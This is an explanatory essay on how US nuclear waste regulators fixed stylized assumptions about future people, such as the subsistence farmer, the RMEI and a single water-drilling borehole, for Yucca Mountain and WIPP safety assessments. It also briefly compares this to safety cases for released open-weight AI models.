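# Stylized assumptions about future people in nuclear waste regulation, and whether they could serve for released AI models

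## Why must a repository's safety assessment assume anything about future people?

A geological repository is a set of tunnels, mined several hundred meters down in stable rock, where radioactive waste is meant to stay permanently. Workers put the waste in the tunnels in sealed canisters, backfill the tunnels and close the shafts. After that, containment depends on the packaging and the rock, with nobody on duty. In October 2026 Finland became the first country to license the operation of a repository for used reactor fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports a capacity of 6,500 tonnes of uranium, and Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) describes iron-and-copper canisters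 in tunnels 400 to 450 meters below Olkiluoto island.

To license a repository, a regulator has to judge whether it will harm people who live thousands of years from now. That judgment requires some account of whether those people live nearby, where they get their water, and whether they drill.

In the United States the question has come up at two sites. Yucca Mountain, a ridge of hardened volcanic ash in Nevada, has been the only candidate for the country's spent fuel and high-level waste since Congress singled it out in 1987. The plan was to place 70,000 metric tons of waste about 300 meters below the surface and at least that far above the water table, according to a 1995 National Academies report. The same report found no scientific basis for forecasting human behavior. The repository was never finished, and *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson,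 2026) calls the site abandoned, though the federal safety rule for it remains in force.

The other site is the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), which is in salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico, about 2,100 feet (640 meters) underground according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It takes waste that comes from nuclear weapons work and contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium, but no spent fuel from commercial reactors.

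At Yucca Mountain, the EPA writes the public health standard, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to license the repository by that standard, and the Department of Energy (DOE), the applicant, builds and runs it (Congressional Research Service, *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, 2008). At WIPP, which DOE also operates, the EPA both writes the standard and periodically certifies that the site still meets it. The split between regulator and applicant matters because a regulator can fix an assumption by rule and require the applicant to use it in its calculations.

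### A result that nobody can observe

Each radioactive isotope has a fixed half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. It is 30 years for cesium-137, about 24,000 years for plutonium-239, and about 2.2 million years for neptunium-237. The Academies' committee expected most of the original radioactivity to decay behind the barriers, but some of the long-lived remainder to eventually escape, perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands of years after closure.

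No inspector can wait for that, so monitoring cannot settle whether a site complies. The National Academies' *Assessing Compliance* (a chapter of the same 1995 report) explains that the remaining method is performance assessment, a computer calculation of how the closed repository may behave and what doses people may receive. The NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical Criteria*, states that proof is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" and that DOE must instead show a "reasonable expectation" of safety.

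Much of the uncertainty is about what the rock is like between the places where people have sampled it. More boreholes would help, but each one may also weaken the barrier. The long timescale is also part of the difficulty, but geologists are used to long spans, and the committee thought the rock at Yucca Mountain was stable enough to model for about a million years.

### From waste to dose

A performance assessment follows the radioactive material step by step. At Yucca Mountain, it starts with which radioactive elements the canisters hold and how much of each is left after a given time. Corrosion then opens small holes in the canisters, water gets in, and dissolved material seeps out, slowly at first. The more mobile elements leave early, and poorly soluble ones such as plutonium leave much later. Water trickling down through the mountain carries them to the aquifer, the water-bearing rock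 below, and the groundwater then carries them roughly south. Some elements stick to mineral surfaces along the way and so move more slowly than the water. Carbon-14 can also escape upward as a gas.

Few of the numbers in this chain are exact. Modelers give each uncertain quantity a range, draw a value from every range, run the chain, and repeat this many times (the Monte Carlo method). The result is a spread of doses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards* applies the limit to the mean of that spread.

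But physics, chemistry and geology alone do not produce a dose. They produce a concentration: so much radioactivity in a liter of groundwater, at a certain place and date. A concentration in an aquifer harms nobody until someone sinks a well and drinks the water, or irrigates crops with it and eats them. For drinking water alone, and supposing that the wells catch all the contamination, the arithmetic is simple:

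annual dose = (R ÷ V) × I × k

Here R is the radioactivity that reaches the wells in a year, V is the volume of water that people pump in that year, I is the volume that one person drinks, and k is the dose from each unit of radioactivity swallowed. Earth scientists can estimate R, but the geology doesn't determine V or I. If a community pumps half as much water and still draws in all the contamination, each drinker's dose doubles. If it pipes its water in from elsewhere, the dose is zero, even if the canisters leak. Two analysts who agree about every property of the mountain can therefore disagree about whether the repository meets the dose limit, because they assume different water use.

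This part of the calculation is called the exposure scenario, the set of assumptions about where people live, what they eat and drink, and how released material reaches them. The National Academies noted that the scenario could easily be one in which no one is harmed, because the area might be empty, or its inhabitants might not use the contaminated groundwater, or they might routinely test and treat it.

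People can also enter the chain much earlier, by drilling into the repository. A borehole through a canister lets the waste bypass both the metal and the rock. The NRC's rule defines human intrusion as any human activity that breaches the repository within its footprint, the area where the waste lies. A crew that drills for water directly above the waste is therefore intruding, while a farmer with a well some kilometers down the groundwater flow is not, even if the water is contaminated.

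Whether an intrusion is inadvertent or deliberate depends on whether the intruder knows about the waste. Water drillers who pass through a corroded canister and notice nothing are inadvertent intruders, while someone who tunnels in to recover plutonium is a deliberate one. Only deliberate intruders have the chance to protect themselves or to decide that the danger is worth it.

### Doses, risks and a yardstick

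The sievert (Sv) measures radiation dose in terms of its biological effect. American documents often use an older unit, the rem, and 1 millisievert (mSv) equals 100 millirem (mrem). Doses are usually compared with natural background radiation, which everyone receives from radon gas, the ground, outer space and their own bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Biological Effects of Radiation* gives this background as about 310 mrem a year for the average US resident, with roughly as much again from medicine and other human-made sources. A Department of Energy chart (2022) lists some everyday doses for comparison.

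| Dose | mrem | mSv | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean yearly dose that DOE projected for Yucca Mountain | 2 | 0.02 | Congressional Research Service |
| Round-trip flight, Washington to Seattle | 3.8 | 0.038 | Department of Energy |
| Yucca Mountain yearly limit, first 10,000 years | 15 | 0.15 | Code of Federal Regulations |
| One mammogram | 30 | 0.30 | Department of Energy |
| Yucca Mountain yearly limit, from 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 | 1.0 | Code of Federal Regulations |
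| Natural background, yearly US average | 310 | 3.1 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The limit for the first 10,000 years is about a twentieth of natural background radiation, and the limit for later years is about a third. DOE's projection is far below both, although DOE cautioned that the figure could change if opponents successfully challenged its modeling assumptions during licensing.

Risk is the chance that a dose causes harm, which at low doses mainly means cancer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA put the yearly risk at 5.75 in 100,000 from 100 mrem a year, and at between 7 and 8.5 in a million from 15 mrem a year. Those figures are nearly proportional to dose because radiation standards assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that no data firmly link cancer to doses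 below about 10,000 mrem, and that the straight line may overestimate the danger. Converting dose to risk therefore requires an assumption too, in this case about human bodies. It also assumes today's medicine, since a society with a cure for cancer would face a different risk from the same dose.

### Prediction, bound or convention

An assumption in a safety assessment can be a prediction, a bound or a convention. All three may be worded the same way, but they fail in different ways, so it helps to ask which one is meant.

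A prediction states what will happen, or how likely it is. Geologists can study past eruptions around Yucca Mountain and estimate the chance that a future one will hit the repository. Their estimate may be wrong, and better data can improve it. The NRC's rule depends on such estimates because it requires DOE to leave out natural events with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring.

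A bound is a claim that the truth is no worse than a stated case, so only a worse case can refute it. If nobody knows how strongly the rock holds back a certain element, a modeler may assume that the rock does not hold it back at all. That assumption is probably false, but it overstates the danger, so a site that passes anyway needs no finer analysis. The drawback, as the National Academies observed, is that pessimistic assumptions compound, and enough of them together describe something very unlikely to happen.

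A convention is an instruction to calculate as if something were true. The US government's frontal crash test runs a new car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour with belted dummies inside. The speed is fixed so that every car goes through the same test. It is not a forecast of the buyer's own accident, and many real crashes are worse. Such a convention cannot be false, but it can be a poor choice. A test at 5 miles per hour would be just as uniform, but buyers would learn almost nothing from it.

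The Yucca Mountain rule requires DOE to assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they are on the day it submits its license application. The literature on repositories calls this a stylized assumption, a simplified and fixed description of something unpredictable, adopted so that a calculation can go ahead. It is also a regulatory convention, because the regulator has fixed it by rule for any applicant. It would be absurd as a prediction for the next million years, and it is not a bound, since future people might settle closer to the contamination or eat more food grown with contaminated water. A stylized assumption may still depend on an unstated belief about what is likely, in which case it is a hidden guess.

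Regulators cannot set a cautious bound on human behavior by assuming the worst case. The National Academies pointed out that for any geological repository, one can always imagine someone drilling into the waste and receiving an unacceptable dose. A standard that required safety for that person would forbid every repository, however well sited. Regulators cannot rely on prediction either, since the NRC holds that neither the historic nor the geologic record can give the probability of drilling in the far future. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore excludes human intrusion from the main risk calculation and requires DOE to analyze it separately, "in a stylized manner", to test how well the repository would withstand a breach.

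### The same gap after the release of an AI model

Developers of some AI models face a similar gap. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that are set by training and that the model's behavior depends on, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A person or organization that alters it is a modifier. A common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill, but it can also remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers and researchers want to justify releases with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The nuclear industry uses the same term. Xinhua reported that Finland's regulator had proposed that the operator of the Olkiluoto repository update its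 long-term safety case once disposal is under way. An AI developer can test a model before publishing it, but afterwards it cannot recall the copies or control who modifies them, with what data or for what purpose. A safety case that extends past the day of release therefore has to assume something about future modifiers.

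## Why did the 1995 Academy report conclude that human behavior cannot be predicted?

By 1992, the EPA's general standard for nuclear waste repositories required applicants to estimate how often people would drill into the waste and what would happen when they did. According to the Congressional Research Service, DOE and the NRC objected that parts of the standard might be impossible or impractical to meet at Yucca Mountain. In section 801 of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress ordered a separate standard for that site and told the EPA to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences first.

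The study's appendices, which open with the National Research Council's *Biographical Information on Committee Members*, include the text of the law. Congress asked whether a limit on doses to individuals would protect the public as a whole, whether anyone could set up a system of oversight that would keep people from breaching the repository, and whether scientists could make "scientifically supportable predictions" of the probability that people would breach it within 10,000 years.

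The answers had legal force because the EPA's standard had to be consistent with them. The question about oversight mattered especially because Congress also told the NRC to assume, to the extent the Academy's findings allowed, that DOE's oversight would prevent any dangerous intrusion after closure. If the Academy had agreed that oversight would work, regulators could have assumed that there would be no intruders.

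The National Research Council, which conducts the Academy's studies, appointed a committee of 15 people, mostly earth scientists, engineers and physicists. Robert Fri, a former deputy administrator of the EPA, chaired it. Congress wanted the study by the end of 1993, but the committee released it on August 1, 1995 (EPA, 2001).

The committee answered yes to the question about individual dose limits, provided that policymakers and the public accept that very low doses pose a negligible risk, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting Human Health*. It answered no to the other two questions. It found no scientific basis for assuming that institutions could control the site for more than a few centuries. It also concluded in the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) that nobody can assess how often people will intrude on the site far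 into the future.

### What the committee thought science could and could not bound

The committee thought some natural risks could be assessed despite uncertainty about the future, so uncertainty alone does not explain why it rejected predictions of human behavior. Nobody can say when the next earthquake will strike Yucca Mountain, but geologists can measure how fast the region's faults slip (0.001 to 0.02 millimeters a year). Studies put the largest temporary rise in the water table from an earthquake at about 20 meters, which would leave the waste far above the water. The climate has swung between glacial and interglacial conditions over the past 150,000 years, but the outer limits of that range have stayed fairly stable. The committee even wanted to include volcanic eruptions in the ordinary risk calculation. An eruption through the repository could be catastrophic, but past eruptions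 have also left a geologic record.

All of these estimates assume that the processes that shaped the record will continue much as before. The committee thought this assumption was reasonable for the rock for about a million years, but not for people. Its main evidence was how much had changed in a single century.

One example was drilling. A hundred years before the report, nobody had the equipment to pump water from as deep as it lies under Yucca Mountain, but by 1995 this was feasible. The other was farming. Over the same period, the United States went from a country where most people farmed and grew their own food to one where a few percent of workers farm and most people eat food from elsewhere.

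Both changes directly affect the dose. A forecaster in 1895 who expected the next century to resemble his own time would have assumed that no well could reach the contamination, which gives a dose of zero. He would also have assumed that people near any contaminated well ate almost nothing but local produce, which gives a dose that is too high. A forecast for a million years would have to cover a period ten thousand times as long.

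Knowing Nevada's future climate would not help much in predicting its population, because the number of people cannot be inferred from the amount of water. A cooler and wetter climate might attract more people, but the National Academies noted that the groundwater there could already support a much larger population than lives on it.

It is also hard to predict what future people will want from the ground. Detlof von Winterfeldt's draft literature review for the committee, *Preventing Human Intrusion into a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository* (1994), described two groups of scientists who drew different conclusions from much the same evidence about minerals near the site. The group associated with the State of Nevada's nuclear waste office concluded that there was a real potential for valuable minerals, while the group associated with DOE concluded that the potential was low. They disagreed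 about rock that exists today, and its value in 5,000 years also depends on prices, substitutes and mining methods that nobody knows. A 1989 inventory of the surrounding region's industrial minerals included lithium, which comes from brine about 300 meters down, long before electric cars created a mass market for it.

Finally, nobody can say whether people would notice a breach and repair it. Von Winterfeldt summarized a 1989 study of WIPP by Anderson and colleagues, in which a drilling crew brings radioactive mud to the surface. A worker receives eight times the normal background exposure rate, but total exposure stays minor if someone recognizes the problem quickly. The crew might stop and seal the hole if it carries radiation detectors, but might otherwise leave it open. The committee also saw no sound basis for judging how likely people are to test their well water for contamination.

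### Two estimates of the chance of intrusion

Some analysts had nevertheless put numbers on intrusion. The most common method, von Winterfeldt reported, starts from past drilling. An analyst counts the holes that people have drilled in an area, works out an average rate, and applies that rate to the repository. If holes occur independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one hit is:

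P = 1 − e^(−r × t)

Here r is the average number of holes per year within the repository's footprint and t is the number of years. The resulting probabilities are typically very low. Von Winterfeldt's example was a 1987 paper by Merkhofer and Keeney. They put the probability over 10,000 years at about 1 in 1,000 for some candidate sites and judged it to be below 1 in 10,000 for Yucca Mountain.

Working backwards from the Yucca Mountain figure, the formula gives a rate of less than one drilling hit on the waste in 100 million years. Researchers studying volcanism at the site had suggested the same rate as a level below which the danger of an eruption might be negligible. Past drilling near the site may well have been sparse, but land ownership is part of the reason to expect that. Nobody lived within 20 miles because the nearer land was public. Holding r constant for 10,000 years is also a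 forecast about society, and the committee's own example shows how wrong such a forecast can be within a century.

Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth used a different method at WIPP in 1991, so von Winterfeldt was partly reviewing his own work. They divided 16 experts from various disciplines into four teams and let each team choose its approach. The Southwest Team drew an event tree, a diagram that splits the future into branches and gives each one a probability. The team split its branches by who controls the area and how technology develops. The branches that ended in inadvertent intrusion had a total probability of 0.0406, and a single branch accounted for 0.04 of that.

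The Boston Team wrote stories as well. In one, a transport tunnel from Houston to Los Angeles passes close to WIPP at a depth of 2,000 feet, and its construction disrupts the repository. The organizers also asked individual members for probabilities. Across the four teams, the estimated chance of a significant intrusion within 10,000 years was between 1 and 10 percent.

The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but this does not show that prediction is impossible, because the estimates cover different sites and events. The two sites are in different rock, and the WIPP experts considered tunnels and robot miners as well as ordinary boreholes. Von Winterfeldt attributed the gap mostly to such differences in method and in the kind of intrusion. The teams that looked at the same site differed only by a factor of ten, a range that a modeler could carry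 through the calculation, as modelers do with uncertain properties of the rock.

Von Winterfeldt had two better arguments than the spread of the experts' numbers. First, nobody can list every possible future society or every way it might intrude, so the probabilities of the listed scenarios do not add up to a total risk. Second, the experts had very little to base their numbers on. He asked what one could measure today to find out whether society in 1,000 years will be more advanced than ours, and whether any expert knows more about this than anyone else. In one WIPP team, three members thought that active control of the site had less than a 10 percent chance of surviving beyond 200 years, while a colleague believed that well-designed controls could work for up to 2,000, and there was no evidence to settle the disagreement. Another panel, designing warning markers for WIPP, balked at a task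 that it thought would take several hundred probability estimates. It decided that the real lesson was "the need to be ready for anything".

"Cannot be predicted" is a little too strong as a summary. Experts can state probabilities, and extrapolating local drilling for a few decades may be sensible. Von Winterfeldt accepted that probabilities mean something in such cases, though he called them "fairly trivial". But the committee denied that science could support a probability over 10,000 years, which is what Congress had asked about.

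In licensing, a poorly supported estimate of the probability of a breach can decide the case, so the outcome would depend on which experts the applicant had hired. Suppose that a breach would give someone nearby 10 mSv a year. With a probability of 1 in 10,000, it adds 0.001 mSv to the expected dose, far below a limit of 0.15 mSv. With a probability of 1 in 10, it adds 1 mSv, and the repository fails. A poorly supported number may still be better than none for research or planning, and one could argue the same for licensing, since a regulator who grants a license accepts some risk anyway. But that argument doesn't remove the applicant's influence over the result.

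### Who should choose the assumptions?

The calculation still needs some assumption about people. The committee recommended that regulators choose it as a policy decision, through a public rulemaking, before licensing begins. The National Academies wrote that any particular scenario "is likely to be arbitrary", and nobody should read it as a prediction.

This conclusion put the regulator in a difficult position, because American courts can strike down a rule for being arbitrary. The committee acknowledged the difficulty but knew of no scientific method for picking a scenario. A choice can be arbitrary because no evidence singles it out or because nobody has given reasons for it. Rulemaking cannot supply the missing evidence, but it does require the agency to publish its reasons and answer objections.

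The committee also set limits on the choice. It adopted the advice to use present knowledge and "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations most national regulators draw on. For instance, a regulator may not assume that future doctors will cure cancer.

The committee thought the applicant should not have to propose and defend the scenario. People would suspect the applicant of picking one that gave the result it wanted, but they might accept a scenario as a fair test if the regulator had fixed it in an open process. The committee described this as a problem of perception, but the applicant also has a real incentive to pick a favorable scenario, because the scenario "will greatly influence" whether the site can comply. The dispute over minerals shows the problem on a small scale, since each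 side's scientists reached the conclusion that suited the office they were associated with.

A regulator that already knows what dose a scenario will produce can also be tempted to set the limit to match. The committee therefore did not want the EPA to choose its risk limit when it already knew the scenario's assumptions.

The committee recommended using one scenario, or a few at most. With many scenarios, the regulator and the applicant would have to claim that they had covered every reasonable future, which nobody can defend. The committee granted that testing many scenarios might lead to a more cost-effective design, as some people argued, but thought that the regulator must judge compliance against a single level of protection.

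The committee was also the source of the Yucca Mountain rule's separate treatment of human intrusion. It wanted analysts to assume a breach and calculate the consequences without weighting them by probability. Regulators later specified the breach as a single borehole.

Von Winterfeldt had doubts about a similar approach. He argued that if a standard limits the consequences of certain specified intrusions, a real intrusion could still turn out worse. The regulator would then have to decide how bad a case the standard should cover, which again requires considering probabilities. He proposed instead that every ten years, one panel would try to think of ways to break into the repository over the next century or so, and another would try to stop them. The committee's approach avoids his objection only if everyone treats the specified breach as a test and not as the worst case. His proposal would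 let people correct their assumptions as society changed, but it requires institutions that keep meeting and gives a regulator no fixed test for deciding on a license.

### The statistical group and the subsistence farmer

The committee agreed that regulators should fix the exposure scenario but disagreed about what it should be. All members accepted the use of a critical group, a small and fairly uniform set of people expected to receive the highest doses, whose average dose is compared with the limit. By the ICRP's criterion, doses within the group should vary by no more than a factor of ten. Using a group keeps a few people with unusual habits from determining the result. During the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell nuclear plant in England, for example, a survey found several people who lived almost entirely on local clams, and the British analysts left them out of the critical group.

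The committee disagreed about how to identify the group when its members do not exist yet. A substantial majority preferred the statistical method in Appendix C. Analysts would first choose a type of community, such as the farmers of today's Amargosa Valley, and survey its soils, wells and food sources. Next they would simulate the plume of contaminated groundwater many times. For each plume, they would find the period of greatest exposure, place imaginary farms on the map according to how suitable the land is, and pick out the areas with the highest average risk. Finally, they would average the results over all the plumes.

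Appendix D is much simpler. It places a subsistence farmer above the most contaminated groundwater, unless a natural feature prevents drilling there. The farmer drinks only that water and grows all of his food with it.

| | Statistical group (Appendix C) | Subsistence farmer (Appendix D) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where soil, slope and depth to water make farming likely | Where the groundwater is most contaminated |
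| Food and water | The mix that the chosen community uses | All from the contaminated well |
| Chance that someone uses the worst water | Estimated from land and farming data | Taken as certain |
| Figure compared with the limit | Average over many simulated groups | A fixed fraction of the farmer's risk |

The fixed fraction is itself a convention. Appendix D uses about one-half, which is the average, (0.1 + 1) ÷ 2, if risks in the group are spread evenly between one-tenth of the farmer's risk and all of it. The report's main text uses one-third.

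A made-up case shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose the plume is most concentrated under a rocky slope and only a tenth as concentrated under good farmland further on. A subsistence farmer on the slope receives a dose of 100 units, which makes the average for his group about 50. The statistical method would place few farms or none on the slope, so its most exposed people would be those on the farmland. If they get half of their food and water locally, their dose is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 units. The results differ by a factor of ten for the same leak because the two methods place the most exposed people in different locations.

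Fred Phillips, a hydrologist on the committee, later gave an account of risk that helps to explain the appeal of the statistical approach. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste 84th Meeting* (1996), he broke an individual's risk down into roughly these parts:

risk = chance that waste escapes × chance that people come into contact with it × chance that their habits expose them × dose × cancer risk per unit of dose

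Phillips said the original reason for geological disposal was to put waste far from where people live. If a standard takes into account the chance of contact, a site in an empty desert gets credit for being empty. Assuming a subsistence farmer sets that chance at 1, which removes the credit. Phillips conceded that a risk standard of this kind does not assure the protection of any particular individual. He thought a strict limit on the most exposed person's dose made sense mainly where someone can control that dose, as when an inspector tests a well and shuts it down.

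Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley and a member of the committee, rejected the statistical method in a long dissent, which the National Research Council printed as Appendix E. He argued that the subsistence farmer is a bounding case, meaning that if the farmer is safe, so is everyone else with a normal diet and normal sensitivity to radiation. Britain, Sweden, Finland, Canada and Switzerland followed similar practices, as did staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who modeled a farm family of three.

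He thought the statistical group only looked more scientific. Analysts could base it on almost any population, and some of its supporters had suggested Las Vegas. It also assumed that what matters is where people farm, although water can be pumped in one place and used in another. Someone had already proposed pumping groundwater near Yucca Mountain for sale.

Pigford also objected to the averaging, because an analyst could lower the calculated risk just by drawing larger areas. If ten people receive 10 units each, the average is 10. Extending the area to include ninety more people who receive 1 unit each lowers the average to 1.9, although nobody is safer. The committee knew that analysts might manipulate the procedure, and hoped that guidelines written during the rulemaking would address some of the pitfalls.

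Fri replied in Appendix F that Pigford was entitled to his view, but that his argument was "fundamentally a policy argument rather than a scientific one". Some members feared that the subsistence farmer could become the kind of extreme case that a critical group is meant to exclude. Fri was right that no evidence about the future could settle the matter, but the same is true of the majority's preference. As the committee itself had said, data on today's farmers cannot show where people will live in 100,000 years.

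Pigford's best point holds whichever scenario is more realistic. He wrote that if the country wanted a more lenient test for Yucca Mountain, it would be far better to raise the permitted dose or risk than to get the same effect through assumptions about where people live and what they eat. Anyone can see a higher limit and object to it, but few people would notice that the choice of a reference population had lowered the calculated dose. Fri agreed that the point at which cautious assumptions become extreme was crucial, and he wanted the fullest public discussion of it. The EPA eventually settled the question with a rule that defined its own hypothetical person.

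## What drilling event did regulators write into the Yucca Mountain rule?

The Yucca Mountain rule requires DOE to assume that a crew looking for water drills straight through one corroded waste package into the aquifer, and that nobody seals the hole properly. DOE must then calculate the yearly dose to the reasonably maximally exposed individual (RMEI), a hypothetical person who lives downstream in the groundwater flow and whose dose determines compliance.

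The EPA and the NRC both wrote a drilling event into their regulations, starting from the single borehole that the Academy's committee had suggested. eCFR's *Human-Intrusion Standard* contains the EPA's version, in sections 197.25 and 197.26 of Title 40. NRC's *Human intrusion scenario*, section 63.322 of Title 10, repeats the EPA's drilling assumptions almost word for word and adds one about solid waste.

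Each assumption rules out something else that DOE might have calculated, and most of them push the dose in a clear direction.

| What DOE must assume | What this rules out | Effect on the calculated dose |
|---|---|---|
| One intrusion, by people exploring for groundwater | No intrusion; repeated drilling; mines and tunnels | Higher than with no drilling, lower than with repeated drilling |
| The hole goes through a degraded waste package and into the uppermost aquifer | A hole that misses every package or stops above the water | Higher |
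| The crew uses methods now common in the region | Slanted, horizontal or robotic drilling, which could pierce several packages | Lower |
| Nobody seals the hole carefully, and natural processes gradually change it | A lasting plug; a shaft that stays open forever | Higher than with a plug, lower than with an open shaft |
| Only material that travels down the hole to the aquifer counts | Waste that the crew brings to the surface | Lower |
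| No solid waste falls down the hole (NRC only) | Fragments of waste landing in or near the groundwater | Lower |
| No unlikely natural event adds to the release | An eruption that strikes the breached repository | Lower |

### Why one hole, and why for water?

*Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1999), the EPA's proposal, assumed that someone would drill for water from the top of the mountain, but stated that this was not a prediction. It listed archaeology, mineral exploration and geological research as other reasons to drill there. Water was convenient because it settles several other details. A crew exploring for water with today's equipment starts at the surface, drills a hole of a known width, and keeps going until it reaches the aquifer, whereas a crew exploring for minerals might stop at any depth.

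Some commenters objected that the scenario was unrealistic or even useless because people would drill in the valleys beside the mountain instead. In the final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), the EPA agreed that the mountain has few resources worth drilling for and that wells are more likely in the valleys. But it replied that the Academy had found no scientific basis for ruling intrusion out, and that a public health standard has to cover any route by which people could receive a dose. This reasoning justifies testing the repository against a borehole, though it gives no reason to expect one.

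Other commenters wanted several boreholes. The EPA answered that any number would be speculative, and that scenarios ranging from one hole to many would give widely different doses, "none more or less defensible than any other". That is a good reason to stop debating the number, but not to choose one hole over five. A better reason to choose one is that a critic who expects more holes can scale DOE's result. If ten holes pierce ten similar packages at about the same time, the dose is roughly ten times as high. The EPA also considered using its approach at WIPP, where DOE projects future drilling from past drilling, but decided against it because of the Academy's recommendation.

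The agency had also asked for views on less severe versions. In one, DOE would have weighted the result by the chance that a random hole hits a package, since packages take up only part of the repository's area. In another, the drill would have entered a tunnel but missed the waste. The final rule contains neither. It is strict in this respect, because DOE must treat a hit on a package as certain and still meet the same limit that applies to an undisturbed repository.

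Several commenters thought the EPA should leave the whole subject to the NRC. The EPA refused, but its rule deliberately does not specify how radioactive material gets out of the broken package and down the hole. The EPA left that to the NRC, which may also require DOE to analyze further intrusions if it needs those analyses for a licensing decision.

### What the calculation leaves out

A drill that goes through a waste package brings some of the waste to the surface. The crew would be standing next to it, and people who later lived there might breathe the dust or grow food in the soil. The rule doesn't count the doses any of these people would receive this way. It requires DOE to include "all potential environmental pathways" only for material that has gone down the borehole and reached the aquifer.

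The EPA gave two reasons for this in 1999 and repeated them in 2001. It argued that the dose from waste on the surface results immediately from lifting it out and would be the same however well the repository performs after the breach, and that the dose depends on how the crew drills, not on how well the site contains waste. The Academy's committee had asked for a test of the repository's "resilience", and the EPA took this to mean a test of slow leakage through the hole over a long period.

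The EPA was right that good rock cannot protect people from waste that drilling has brought to the surface. But the surface dose still depends partly on the repository, through what DOE buries and how long the packages keep a drill out. The EPA relied on the strength of those packages elsewhere in the same rule. The drilling crew, or a family living on the site, could well receive a higher dose than the RMEI, and the compliance test would not show it.

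The NRC's extra assumption also makes the test easier to pass. The EPA's text leaves open whether pieces of waste could fall down the hole, while the NRC requires DOE to assume that none do and to count only what water carries. In DOE's model, the hole runs 190 meters from the repository to the water table. Fragments that fell that far would lie in or near the groundwater, and whatever dissolved from them would not have to travel down the borehole first. The NRC gives no reason for this exclusion in the regulation.

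Deliberate intrusion is outside the test too. Some commenters thought it quite likely that future people would dig into the repository to use its contents. The EPA replied that such people would know the risks and would have chosen to accept them, so calculating the consequences would serve no purpose. That reasoning applies to the miners but not to people further down the groundwater flow, who would drink from the contaminated aquifer without having agreed to anything. The EPA also adopted a broader argument from the Academy's committee, that it makes no sense for a standard written today to protect future societies from their own conscious decisions. This argument is more convincing, because no choice of rock or metal would stop a determined mining company.

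### A date that depends on corrosion

Section 197.25 of the rule requires DOE to find the earliest time at which a package has degraded so far that drillers could go through it without noticing, but gives no year for the drilling. The EPA had looked into drilling practice and concluded that a crew that hit an intact package would probably have to do something unusual to get through, such as changing to a specialized bit. It expected packages to remain recognizable to drillers for at least thousands of years.

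This cleverly gets around the committee's finding that nobody can predict when people will intrude. DOE only has to forecast how fast metal corrodes, which experiments can at least inform. But DOE is also the license applicant. The 1999 proposal would have had the NRC specify the drilling date, whereas the final rule has DOE determine it and defend it during licensing.

The date of the intrusion affects the dose because the waste decays, and plutonium-239 decays much faster than neptunium-237. Of the plutonium-239 in a package at closure, about 97 percent is left after 1,000 years, 75 percent after 10,000 years and 0.3 percent after 200,000 years. By then, 94 percent of the original neptunium-237 is still left.

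The date also affects which limit applies. NRC's *Individual protection standard for human intrusion* uses the same two limits as for an undisturbed repository, 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 mrem a year after that. The 2001 rule set no limit for the later period. If drillers could not get through a package unnoticed within 10,000 years, DOE only had to report the dose in its environmental impact statement. A court later sent parts of the standard back to EPA. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) then proposed a limit of 350 mrem a year for the later period, which is more than the average American receives from natural background radiation. EPA's final revision (2008) lowered it to 100 mrem.

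A stronger package therefore helps DOE in two ways. The intruders encounter less radioactivity, and if the drilling date falls after 10,000 years, the permitted dose is more than six times as high. Some commenters had complained that the scenario would constrain the repository's design. The EPA denied this in 2001, arguing that the drill goes through the package whatever the design. That is true, but the design still affects when the drilling is assumed to happen. In 1999 the agency had itself said that making the use of the result depend on that date had the advantage of encouraging a robust design.

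By starting at the first date when drillers would notice nothing, the clause also assumes that drillers who did notice something would do no harm. A crew that struck hard metal in the year 3000 might stop and investigate, or it might fit a better bit and carry on without knowing that the metal contains nuclear waste. In the second case the intrusion would still be inadvertent and the package would still hold almost all of its plutonium, but DOE would not have to calculate the dose.

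### What DOE calculated

DOE applied for a license in June 2008, a few months before the EPA set the final limits. Its safety analysis report, the *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, therefore quotes the proposed limit of 350 mrem. DOE put the intrusion at 200,000 years after closure, so only the limit for the later period applied. Under the 2001 rule, no limit would have applied to an intrusion that late.

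The date is later than one might expect from DOE's other results. In its calculation for an undisturbed repository, failed packages begin to cause doses after about 20,000 years. The dates probably differ because water can get in through a cracked weld, and the package can start to leak, long before the rest of the metal is thin enough for a driller to go through it without noticing. The package counts as degraded for the drilling test only at that later point.

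In DOE's results for the undisturbed repository, a single number describing how temperature affects corrosion of the packages' outer alloy accounted for about 85 percent of the uncertainty in the dose at 600,000 years. DOE nevertheless used one fixed date for the intrusion. That is acceptable if the date is early enough to allow for faster corrosion than expected, and the rule does require the earliest possible time. But using a single date makes the test depend heavily on one judgment.

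From that date on, DOE followed the waste in much the same way as in its main assessment:

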